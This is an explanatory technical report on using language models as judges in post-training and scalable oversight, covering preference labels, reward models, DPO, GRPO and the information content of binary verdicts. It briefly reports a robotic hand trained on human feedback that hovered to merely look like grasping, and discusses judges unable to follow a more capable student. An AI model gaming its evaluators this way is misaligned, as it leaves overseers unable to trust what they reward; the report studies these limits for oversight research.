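# Language models as judges for scalable oversight: whether binary preference labels are enough to train more capable models

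## Background: why models judge other models, and what the labels are asked to do

A large language model learns in two stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next fragment of text across a vast body of writing, which gives it most of its knowledge and fluency. The resulting model can continue almost any document, but it is an unreliable assistant. It may respond to a question with more questions, because documents that contain one question often contain several. Post-training turns the model into a usable assistant. Developers train it on examples of good answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and developers score them, then adjust its parameters to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

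A script can score a sum by comparing it with a known answer, or a computer program by running tests. Deciding which of two condolence letters is kinder, or which explanation of a diagnosis a patient would follow, takes judgement that no script can provide, and developers increasingly get it from another language model. An LLM judge is a language model that compares, scores or checks another model's outputs. This report calls the model trained on those verdicts the student, though many papers call it the policy.

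A binary preference label is the simplest verdict a judge can give. It records which of two answers to the same prompt the judge preferred, but not why or by how much. Suppose a student writes two explanations of why leaves change colour, and the judge narrowly prefers the second because the first confused two pigments. The label records only that the judge preferred the second.

### Learning from human comparisons

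People gave these labels first. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari players without giving them a score or any other formula for success. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the clip that better fitted a short description of the task. They could also call the clips equal or say that they could not compare them, and the researchers left out the pairs that could not be compared. A typical choice took three to five seconds. A second neural network, the reward model, learned to predict these choices by giving each clip a numerical score, and the robots and Atari players were then trained to increase their predicted scores.

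With this method, the contractors judged less than 1% of what the robots and players did, and about an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, a movement that is hard to define with a formula. People can often recognise good behaviour that they could not demonstrate, and the method relies on this. In some tasks the contractors also found it easier to compare two clips than to give one an absolute score. The researchers allowed for mistakes in the labels by assuming that a person answers at random a tenth of the time, however obvious the better clip is.

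The same method became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when it was applied to chatbots. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were all using it to finish training their main models by the time *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) surveyed its weaknesses.

### Where human labelling runs short

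*AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, gives two practical reasons why people cannot supply all the supervision: frequent evaluation is expensive, and some model outputs are too complex for people to evaluate.

Human labels are expensive even when the material is easy to judge. A typical RLHF run needs tens of thousands of them, and a developer who changes the objective may have to collect them again. Labellers often earn a fixed sum per example, which, as Casper and colleagues point out, rewards cutting corners. Some knowledge workers now hand their tasks to chatbots. Meanwhile, the volume of AI output has grown enormously. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. They expect there to be too much output for humans to review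 long before it becomes too difficult for experts to understand.

The difficulty of evaluation is the more persistent problem, because spending more money does not remove it. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which people checking a model's summaries missed over half of the critical errors, even with no time limit. In another case, people supervised a robotic hand through flat images, and the hand learned to hover between the viewer and the object. This looked like grasping, and people labeled it as such. The survey treats careless mistakes as something better practice can reduce, but it classes people's inability to evaluate hard tasks as a fundamental limit that no version of RLHF can fully overcome.

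### AI feedback and the LLM judge

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic used a model to do part of the labelling for an assistant meant to be both helpful and harmless. They used 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness and no human labels for harmlessness. To get the harmlessness labels, they had an early version of the assistant write two answers to a prompt likely to draw out bad behaviour. They then gave a separate feedback model the conversation, one of 16 written principles picked at random, and the two answers as options A and B, and recorded the probability it gave each letter. They combined the resulting 182,831 AI comparisons with the human ones to train a reward model, then followed the ordinary RLHF procedure. People still determined what counted as harmless, but only through the principles and a handful of worked examples.

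Crowdworkers who talked to the finished models rated those trained on AI labels as more harmless than those trained on human labels. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of AI feedback, because the crowdworkers had instructions to prefer answers that engaged with a question over equally harmless ones that dodged it, whereas the older human labels had probably rewarded dodging. When the feedback model answered without writing out its reasoning first, training on its probabilities worked much better than training on the same probabilities rounded to a win or loss, so the experiment that established AI feedback did not rely on a single bit per comparison.

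The name "LLM-as-a-judge" and the first systematic test came half a year later, from Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They wanted to rank chatbots, and they used human opinion as the gold standard, meaning the trusted verdict against which a judge is measured. (Other studies use a verified answer or the verdict of a stronger model.) Six models answered 80 two-part questions, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on which answers were better. Excluding ties, OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with a human voter 85% of the time, while two human voters agreed with each other 81% of the time. Including ties, the figures were 66% and 63%.

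The finding that a strong judge agrees with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agree with each other, did much to make LLM judges respectable. That figure averaged easy and hard cases, with agreement ranging from about 70% when the two chatbots were close in ability to nearly 100% when one was far better. Training usually compares two answers from the same student, so it tends to resemble the close cases. On *JudgeBench* (2024), a harder test that soon followed, a judge built on GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, scored 56.57%, where random guessing would score about 50%. All these models are now far behind the best, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

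### Scalable oversight, and who is judging whom

In 2016, Dario Amodei and colleagues described scalable oversight as the problem of making good use of limited human supervision in training. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) set a more demanding standard. It called for supervision, whether as labels, reward signals or critiques, that stays reliable after models reach and then exceed roughly human ability. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) likewise calls for accurate training supervision on tasks too complex for people to verify.

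An LLM judge does much to solve the 2016 problem because it is cheap. In one training run in *Autorubric* (2026), a Gemini 3 Flash judge scored every answer over 50 training steps for about $12 in total. Low cost does not help with the problem that Bowman and colleagues describe. In their experiment, participants questioned an unreliable chatbot and then gave their own answers to difficult multiple-choice questions. They scored about 10 percentage points higher than the chatbot alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. When an LLM judge labels the training data, by contrast, no person reviews each verdict. Bai and colleagues state that AI supervision can keep up only if the supervisor's capability grows in proportion to the student's and the supervisor stays faithful to the intended goals.

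Whether the supervisor does keep up depends on the pairing, and the literature often runs different pairings together under the one name.

Many experiments use a judge that is more capable than the student, which is closer to teaching than to oversight. In *Rubricon* (2026), Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite grades the answers of Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, against a rubric, which is a list of written criteria. Developers can also train a smaller judge to imitate stronger models. For *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), a mid-sized judge learned to reproduce the median scores that several frontier models gave to sample answers, and then supplied the rewards. Good results from these setups are weak evidence about the most capable models, because no stronger model exists to judge them.

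A peer judge has about the same ability as the student and may be a copy of it. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) uses two instances of Qwen 2.5 7B as judge and student. A laboratory can always find a peer judge, even for its best model, because it can have the model judge itself. But a peer may share the student's blind spots.

Safety researchers worry most about the remaining pairing, in which the judge is weaker than its student. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) defines scalable oversight as weaker AI systems supervising stronger ones.

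It can be hard to tell which of these situations an experiment represents. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains a student of eight billion parameters with a judge of four billion. But the judge is a newer model that reasons at length before it scores and was trained on the verdicts of a much larger model, so parameter counts reveal little about which of the two is more capable. A judge's accuracy also depends on the information it is given. When Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade mathematics answers, it passed wrong ones in 14 of 20 trials. When they had the same model solve each problem separately and then showed it its own solution as a reference, that fell to 3 of 20.

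### How far judges are used in training in 2026

Models now routinely judge answers to tasks where nobody can check them mechanically. Liu and colleagues at Meta and Yale call reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback the predominant approach for such tasks, with a reward model or an LLM judge supplying the signal. Models can label far more data than people could. Liu, Zeng and colleagues at Skywork AI (2025) gathered 40 million preference pairs for *Skywork-Reward-V2* and kept 26 million to train reward models. People labelled a small gold set with the help of search engines and AI assistants. LLM judges then labelled more pairs, using some of the human verdicts as examples, which brought the first stage to roughly a million pairs. The second stage covered tens of millions of pairs and involved no human annotation.

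People still take part in the process. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) lists preference selection among the tasks of the company's paid crowd workers. It also describes post-training towards the values in Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of how the model should behave. The section on training data gives no count of human or AI labels, so it doesn't show the proportion of each.

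Safety researchers have proposed more elaborate schemes, such as having two models debate in front of a judge, but Bodkin and colleagues find no documented case of a frontier laboratory using such scalable oversight protocols in production. The public record therefore suggests that most judges used in training have no opposing model to point out what they have missed.

### Three questions about one label

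Whether binary labels are enough to train a more capable model depends on three conditions, and a label can meet one but not another.

A binary preference label carries at most one bit of information, while the two answers it compares may run to thousands of words and differ in a dozen ways. A developer can collect millions of labels, so whether they are enough depends on how much information they provide together and which distinctions they can't recover, however many are collected.

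Collecting more labels is less help when the labels may be wrong. It averages out a judge's random errors, but if the judge makes the same mistake every time, more labels teach the student that mistake more thoroughly. This danger grows once the student can do things that the judge cannot follow.

People who train models on preference labels usually assume that the labels convey only quality. Magistrali and colleagues state this assumption explicitly, describing binary labels as a low-bandwidth signal, grounded in the meaning of the answers and "reflecting only the relative quality of two candidate responses". But even an accurate judge can produce labels that convey something else. When two answers are equally good, a judge that must choose will still produce a label, and something other than quality will decide it. If the same factor decides thousands of such ties, the student model receives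 a consistent training signal that nobody intended.

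## From two answers to a changed model: how a verdict is made and used

In the earlier example, the student gives two explanations of why leaves change colour in autumn. In answer A, it claims that leaves make their yellow carotenoids in autumn, which is true only of the red anthocyanins. In answer B, it correctly explains that the carotenoids were there all summer, masked by green chlorophyll. A judge reads both answers, a program extracts a verdict from the judge's output, and a training algorithm uses that verdict to adjust the student's parameters. At each step, the developer decides how much of the judge's assessment to keep.

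### Asking for a verdict

In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees the question and both answers in one prompt. To compare summaries, *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) asked GPT-4 for a one-sentence comparison and then, on a new line, only the letter "A" or "B". The prompt in *EnGRICH* (2026) asks for the reasons and the choice in separate tags, so a program can easily find the letter.

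A judge that must choose between A and B cannot report a tie. The judge in *Each Prompt Matters* (2025) can, and its developers added 6,000 tied examples to teach it when to do so. During the student's training, however, an answer earned a reward of 1 if it beat or tied with a reference answer and 0 if it was worse, so ties counted as wins.

In single-answer scoring, the judge rates one answer at a time, often from 1 to 10. One prompt for this, from Zheng and colleagues, includes a reference answer and an instruction to identify and correct mistakes before rating. Scoring needs one call per answer instead of one per pair. However, the scores are often too coarse to separate two decent answers, and both explanations of autumn leaves might well get a 4. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), Girrbach, Su and colleagues had 12 judges score the answers to 5,000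 prompts, ten times each. Even the most consistent judges gave their most common score only 70% to 80% of the time. The scores also bunched near the top of the scale. On a five-point scale, Llama 70B scored the preferred answer strictly higher in 50.1% of pairs and at least as high in 92.6%, so it tied the two answers in more than 40% of pairs.

The same judge can even contradict itself between the two formats, as *FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) notes. Which format is more accurate seems to depend on the judge. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) tested several judges on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 answer pairs with a known better answer. At its best, GPT-4o picked the better answer 90.5% of the time when comparing and 88.0% when scoring. The much smaller Llama-3.1-8B did better when scoring, at 79.3% against 74.2%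 for comparing. The researchers suspect that a judge needs more ability to make use of two answers at once. The models date from 2024, so the gaps between formats now matter more than the accuracies.

A rubric divides the assessment into smaller questions. For the leaves prompt, one criterion might be whether the answer mentions the breakdown of chlorophyll, and another whether it gets the origin of the carotenoids right. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), language models used a reference answer to write 7 to 20 criteria per prompt and marked each as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. Training prompts in *Autorubric* came with an average of 7.44 yes-or-no criteria each, written by experts.

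The developer still has to combine the results into one number. According to *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026), a common approach is to add up the points for the criteria an answer meets. An answer that names the wrong pigment and one that doesn't mention chlorophyll can then get the same reward. The paper instead uses a statistical model from educational testing, which treats the pattern of passes and fails as evidence about a single underlying quality.

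A judge can also rank several answers at once. In one *RMGAP* (2026) format, the judge orders four answers, which then receive 4, 3, 2 and 1 points.

Any of these judges may be a general-purpose model or one trained to judge. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) uses "LLM-as-a-judge" only for off-the-shelf models, and "generative reward model" for models that write out a judgement before stating a preference. Both are LLM judges in the broad sense. A scalar reward model maps each answer to a number without writing a judgement.

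### Reasoning before the verdict

Many prompts require the judge to write an explanation before its verdict. The explanation may identify the pigment error, but it doesn't always make the verdict more accurate. When Wang, Zhang and Choi averaged over the judge's possible scores, direct scoring won 30 of 40 comparisons against scoring after a brief explanation. For a straight choice between two answers, explanations usually helped, and small judges depended on them. Prometheus-2-7B, a model trained for judging, fell from 75.4% to 33.4% on human-labelled chatbot answers when it had to choose without explaining.

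They attribute the harm to the written explanation narrowing the range of scores the judge is likely to give. A judge that might have given either a 7 or an 8 will almost certainly give an 8 once it has written that the answer is clear and well organised. On RewardBench, the typical spread of GPT-4o's scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, was 0.103 without an explanation and 0.039 with one. The experiment used only one explanation prompt per format and did not include judges trained to reason at length.

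Training can make a judge's reasoning much more useful. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained judges of short stories to match a larger model's verdicts. A four-billion-parameter judge that reasoned first matched 60.0% of those verdicts before training and 83.2% afterwards. At every size they tried, trained judges that reasoned were more accurate than trained judges that gave only a letter. But when the researchers used the judges to train student models, the letter-only judges produced better writers in seven of eight matched settings, according to the larger model.

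This reversal calls for some caution because the two kinds of judge had also been trained by different methods, and the larger model that rated the students itself gave only a letter. A limited follow-up with a different evaluator was inconclusive. Still, the result is a reason not to choose a judge for training purely by its accuracy on a fixed set of pairs.

### What the written verdict leaves out

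A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and software then picks one. When a judge writes "8", it has also given some probability to 7 and 9. Suppose it gives answer A a 60% chance of 8, 30% of 7 and 10% of 9, and answer B a 60% chance of 8, 30% of 9 and 10% of 7. The most likely score is 8 for both, so the written verdicts tie. But the probability-weighted averages are 7.8 for A and 8.2 for B.

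Wang, Zhang and Choi compared these two ways of reading a verdict across four judges, several formats and two benchmarks. The average was more accurate than the most likely verdict in 92 of 120 cases. When judges scored single answers on RewardBench without explaining their scores, using the average raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0% and Llama-3.1-8B's from 72.2% to 79.3%.

Most of this gain came from ties. The most likely scores tied in 17% of pairs for GPT-4o and 35% for Llama. On those pairs, the average still identified the better answer 72% and 69% of the time, respectively. Where there was no tie, the two methods were about equally accurate. On a 99-point scale instead of a nine-point one, GPT-4o's most likely scores still tied in 20% of pairs and Llama's in 24%.

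Probabilities also help when a judge's verdict depends on the order of the answers, a bias that developers commonly handle by asking twice, once in each order. Suppose the judge gives answer B a 90% chance of being better in one order and 40% in the other. The two written verdicts cancel out, but averaging the probabilities gives B a 65% chance, so B wins. In a test where Llama could choose either answer or a tie, combining the two orders before picking a verdict raised its accuracy on RewardBench from 56.7% to 73.1%. Raychev and colleagues simply left out pairs whose two verdicts cancelled.

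A judge can also score a single answer by responding to a yes-or-no question about it, with the probability of "yes" as the score. Girrbach and colleagues found that these probabilities usually identified the better of two answers at least as well as written scores out of ten did. They were worse at reproducing graded ratings because they clustered near 0 and 1.

Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, looked for information that is missing even from these probabilities. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a judge's internal activations, to predict human preferences. In one test, they used the adversarial part of the LLMBar benchmark, where the answer that looks better is worse. The verdicts of 50 judges agreed with the human labels only 45.6% of the time on average, even with both answer orders combined. A probe on the same judges reached 84.6%.

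That comparison makes the probe look better than it is, since always choosing the shorter answer would score 79.9% on this test. After the researchers removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the probe scored 68.6%, against 50.7% for a control trained on shuffled labels. So the judges' activations contained information about quality that their verdicts did not reflect. But finding it required human labels, and the probe's success doesn't show that the judges used this information.

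The advantage also varied greatly between tasks. Across eight benchmarks, the probe averaged 72.1%, compared with 62.5% for verdicts combined over both orders. Most of the difference came from two benchmarks where length is a strong clue to the right answer. The probe gained almost nothing on JudgeBench and did not help when judges scored single answers against a rubric. Averaging a judge's probabilities is therefore the more dependable improvement, and it needs no human labels.

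### Choosing an answer without training

The simplest use of a verdict leaves the student unchanged. In best-of-n selection, the student writes n answers to a prompt, the judge scores them, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. If a student explains autumn leaves correctly 20% of the time, and its attempts are independent, 16 attempts will include at least one correct explanation 97% of the time. Whether the user sees a correct one depends on the judge's scores, and if five answers tie for the top score, the choice among them is random.

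Rafailov and colleagues found that best-of-n works well for dialogue and summarisation, with gains levelling off at roughly 64 to 128 answers. But the developer pays for all those answers every time someone asks a question. Training costs more at first, but afterwards the student can give a better answer on its first attempt.

### From labels to a reward model

The older way to train on preference labels starts with a reward model. To get scores out of wins and losses, the developer needs an assumption that connects the two. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model:

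$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two answers, and $r(x,y)$ is the hidden score of answer $y$. The left side is the probability that the judge prefers $y_1$. The logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of winning. With a gap of 1, the higher-scoring answer has a 73% chance, and with a gap of 2, it has an 88% chance. Because only the gap matters, adding 5 to the score of every answer about leaves would not change these probabilities. The labels therefore can't determine the overall level of the scores for a prompt, and a score of 3 for an answer about leaves need not mean the same quality as a score of 3 for a condolence letter.

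To build the reward model, the developer usually takes a language model and adds a final layer that outputs one number. Training then minimises this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The reward model has parameters $\phi$ and gives scores $r_\phi$. $D$ is the collection of labelled pairs, and $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the winning and losing answers in a pair. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over those pairs, and the logarithm is natural. If the judge preferred answer B to answer A, the loss on that pair is 0.31 when the reward model scores B one point higher, 0.69 when the scores are equal, and 1.31 when it scores A one point higher. Each training step adjusts the parameters to reduce the average loss.

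When the student then trains on the reward model's scores, a penalty discourages it from drifting too far from its original behaviour. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only for answers like those it was trained on, and without the penalty the student might produce the same high-scoring answer repeatedly.

### Training directly on pairs with DPO

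Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. It starts from the same goal, which is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the student, with parameters $\theta$, writes answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The reference model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, is usually a frozen copy of the student from before this training. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's distribution of answers has moved from the reference, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that movement counts against it.

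This problem has an exact solution. The best possible student, $\pi^*$, takes the reference model's probability for each answer and multiplies it by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, then divides by a constant $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the score gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Calculating $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible answer. But the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, and $Z(x)$ cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Putting what remains into the reward-model loss, with the student in place of $\pi^*$, gives the DPO loss:

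$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The student's own probabilities now serve as the reward model. At the start, the student and the reference are identical, so both log-ratios are 0, the implied preference is 50%, and the loss is 0.69. Suppose that after some training the log-ratio is +2 for the chosen answer B and −1 for the rejected answer A. The student is then 7.4 times as likely as the reference to write B and 0.37 times as likely to write A. Multiplying the difference of 3 by a $\beta$ of 0.1, the default in the original experiments, gives 0.3. The implied preference is therefore 57% and the loss is 0.55.

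At this setting, the difference between the log-ratios has to reach 10 before the implied preference reaches 73%. Small changes to hundreds of tokens can add up to a shift that large, because an answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens.

Each DPO step raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. A weight makes the step larger when the student's implied preference is more wrong. In the example the weight is 0.43, and it would be 0.57 if the two log-ratios were swapped. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a simpler method without this weighting, the model began to repeat single words. The update treats each answer as a whole, so it cannot single out the claim about carotenoids.

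Mukherjee and Sitaram used DPO to test how much the source of the labels matters. They labelled the same pairs with a judge's verdicts, with their probe and with human preferences, and trained a small student on each set. On adversarial LLMBar, the student trained on the judge's verdicts agreed with held-out human labels 46.3% of the time, compared with 78.7% for the probe's labels and 82.5% for human preferences. There were only 80 test pairs, and part of the probe's advantage may come from length. On another benchmark the figures were much closer, at 90.6%, 93.1% and 96.0% respectively. The training method and the amount of information per label were the same each time, so the differences come from which answers the labels favoured.

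In its original form, DPO uses a fixed set of pairs. Raychev and colleagues trained their story-writing student models with online DPO, in which the student keeps writing new pairs as it changes and the judge labels them.

### Scoring a group of answers with GRPO

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares a whole group of answers to the same prompt. Each answer first gets a reward, which can come from a reward model, a rubric or a judge's pass-or-fail verdict. The algorithm then calculates each answer's advantage, meaning how far its reward lies above or below the group's average:

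$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{s}$$

Here, $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, $\mu$ is the mean reward in the group, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The update makes every token in an answer more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Limits on step size and a penalty for moving away from the reference model keep the student from changing too abruptly.

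Suppose the student writes eight explanations of autumn leaves, and the judge passes two with a reward of 1 and fails six with a reward of 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each pass has an advantage of +1.73 and each fail −0.58. This calculation divides by the group size to find the standard deviation, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) does. Dividing by one less than the group size, another common convention, gives +1.62 and −0.54. *OR Else* (2026) lists this choice, group size and the variety of rewards among the things that affect the quality of the estimate.

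If all eight answers pass, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is 0, so the student learns nothing from the verdicts, even if one explanation is far better than the rest. (Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) For training on checkable tasks, NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) left out those that the model already solved every time.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that GRPO, by dividing by the standard deviation, gives extra weight to questions that the student gets nearly all right or nearly all wrong. When four of eight answers pass, each pass has an advantage of +1. When only one passes, it has an advantage of +2.65. This weighting can also amplify the judge's mistakes. If all eight explanations are wrong and the judge passes one, that wrong explanation gets the same +2.65.

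GRPO needs a number for each answer, but a pairwise judge only gives a preference between two. One solution is to compare each answer with a reference answer and use the probability that the judge prefers the new answer as its reward. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this works poorly with judges that reason first, because their probabilities collapse towards 0 or 1. *RRC* instead counts how many times each answer beats the others, which turns binary verdicts into a graded reward. Eight answers make 28 pairs. If the verdicts are consistent, the best answer wins seven times and the worst never wins, and GRPO converts the win counts into evenly spaced advantages from +1.53 to −1.53.

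A judge may give inconsistent verdicts, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Wang, Zhu and colleagues ask the judge about each pair several times and resolve such cycles in favour of the verdicts with the most support. Rewards built from rankings raised their student's score on AlpacaEval2, a chat benchmark, to 41.3%, compared with 35.8% for rewards based on probabilities.

The number of pairs to compare rises quickly as groups grow. For *Nemotron 3 Nano*, the student generated 16 answers to each prompt, which would make 120 pairs. NVIDIA arranged the answers in a ring and had the judge compare each one only with its two neighbours. That takes 16 comparisons, and each answer is shown first once and second once. The judge reasons about the two answers, gives each a helpfulness score from 1 to 5, and rates the comparison from 1 (the first is far better) to 6 (the second is far better). The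 comparison rating is used only when the helpfulness scores tie. If both answers get a 4 and the comparison gets a 3, the scores become 4.5 and 3.5. Each answer's basic reward is the average of its scores from its two comparisons.

NVIDIA has since varied the method. The judge in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) compares all pairs of answers to a prompt. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the judge compares every answer with one fixed answer from another company's model, Gemma 4 31B, and the reward is the mean of the judge's scores on separate criteria. All three systems use comparisons, but they give the student a graded score rather than just a win or loss.

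## How much information a binary label holds

Information theory measures a label's information in bits. One bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer when both answers were equally likely beforehand. Each such answer halves the possibilities, so 20 answers can single out one item among about a million.

Surprising outcomes hold more information than expected ones. Learning that an event of probability $p$ has happened gives $\log_2(1/p)$ bits. Suppose a student solves 1% of the problems in a difficult set, and a checker marks each attempt. A pass gives 6.6 bits, while a fail, which everyone expected, gives 0.014. Fails are so much more common that the average is only 0.08 bits per mark. This average is the entropy of the outcome:

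$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The entropy of a mark is highest, at 1 bit, when passes and fails are equally common. It is 0.81 bits at a pass rate of 25%, 0.47 at 10%, and 0 if the student always passes or always fails. A student that solves 99% of the problems gets 0.08 bits per mark, the same as one that solves 1%. At a 1% pass rate, GRPO with eight answers per prompt wastes 92% of its groups, because they contain no pass and so every advantage in them is 0.

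Comparing two answers from the same student mostly avoids this problem, because either one may win. But a label's entropy is only an upper limit on how much information it holds about quality. If the two answers are equally good and the judge picks at random, the label has a full bit of entropy but holds no information about quality.

### What random errors cost

A judge's mistakes lower the limit further. If the two labels are equally common and the judge errs at random, with accuracy $a$, each label holds $1 - H(a)$ bits of information about which answer is better.

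| Judge's accuracy | Bits per label | Labels needed for one bit |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| 80% | 0.28 | 3.6 |
| 65% | 0.07 | 15 |
| 50% | 0 | no number is enough |

The information per label falls much faster than the accuracy. The GPT-4o judge that scored 56.57% on JudgeBench would provide about 0.012 bits per label if its errors were random, so a developer would need about 80 labels to get one bit. The table assumes that errors are independent, so it doesn't cover mistakes a judge repeats.

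A judge's errors do more damage when correct solutions are rare. If a judge is right 90% of the time on correct and incorrect solutions alike, it passes 10.8% of the solutions from the student that solves 1% of its problems, and only one in twelve of the solutions it passes is correct. Each label has an entropy of 0.49 bits but holds only 0.025 bits of information about correctness.

The formula gives a judge that is wrong 80% of the time the same 0.28 bits as one that is right 80% of the time, because anyone who knew about the errors could reverse the verdicts. A training algorithm does not reverse them, so it also matters whether the judge is right more often than wrong. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models this for pass-or-fail rewards using $J$, the share of correct answers that pass minus the share of incorrect answers that pass. With 80% accuracy on both kinds of answer, $J$ is 0.6. Its analysis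 predicts that random errors will mainly slow learning if $J$ is positive, but that the student will get worse if $J$ is negative.

Experiments partly support this. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, reports that Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500, a set of math problems, rose from 4.82% to 72.02% with the rewards reversed on 40% of the training questions. With no reward errors, it rose to 75.85%. Independent errors at the 40% rate would leave only 0.03 bits per label. But reversing all the rewards for a question still separates the correct answers from the incorrect ones, so it destroys less information than scattered errors do. In another experiment, reversing just 10% of individual rewards lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 percentage points.

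Tolerance of wrong labels also depends heavily on the student. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of its rewards were reversed, although $J$ was 0.4 and the theory predicted only slower learning. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced correct reference answers with the student's own most common wrong answer. Qwen models tolerated this on up to 70% of mathematics and science questions, but their performance fell at 50% on graph problems, as Llama's did. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reached a more pessimistic conclusion. With half the labels wrong, accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition showed signs of collapse after 400 training steps, while a model trained on clean data kept improving. Five newer algorithms did no better than ordinary GRPO. A developer therefore can't predict from the judge's accuracy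 alone how well a particular student will learn.

### Counting the bits in a training run

Even if every label is correct, a training run provides few bits of information compared with the size of the model. One way to test whether those bits are enough is to restrict training to a smaller part of the model.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the model's weight matrices, the large tables of numbers that hold most of its parameters, and trains a small adapter for each matrix. At rank 1, the smallest setting, an adapter is one column of numbers and one row. Multiplying them gives a change for every entry in the matrix, but training adjusts only the numbers in the column and the row.

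John Schulman and colleagues used this method in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025). They trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each and a reward for a correct final answer. At one bit per attempt, the run supplied at most 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for this model has 3 million parameters, almost ten times that number. Schulman and colleagues made the same estimate for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its training had 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question. These 5.3 million attempts supplied at most 5.3 million bits.

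If these counts are right, a rank-1 adapter can hold all the information the rewards provide. In the experiments, rank-1 adapters with a suitable learning rate did reach the same accuracy as full fine-tuning, which changes all eight billion parameters. When Thinking Machines trained models on written examples instead, the smallest adapters ran out of capacity and fell behind.

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) went much further. Its method, TinyLoRA, fixes a set of random changes to the model's weights in advance and trains only how much of each to apply. The same few numbers can control every layer of the model. Training 13 of them, stored in 26 bytes, raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, from 76% to 91%. Training 120 raised it to 95%. Training the same 13 parameters on worked solutions raised it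 to only 83%.

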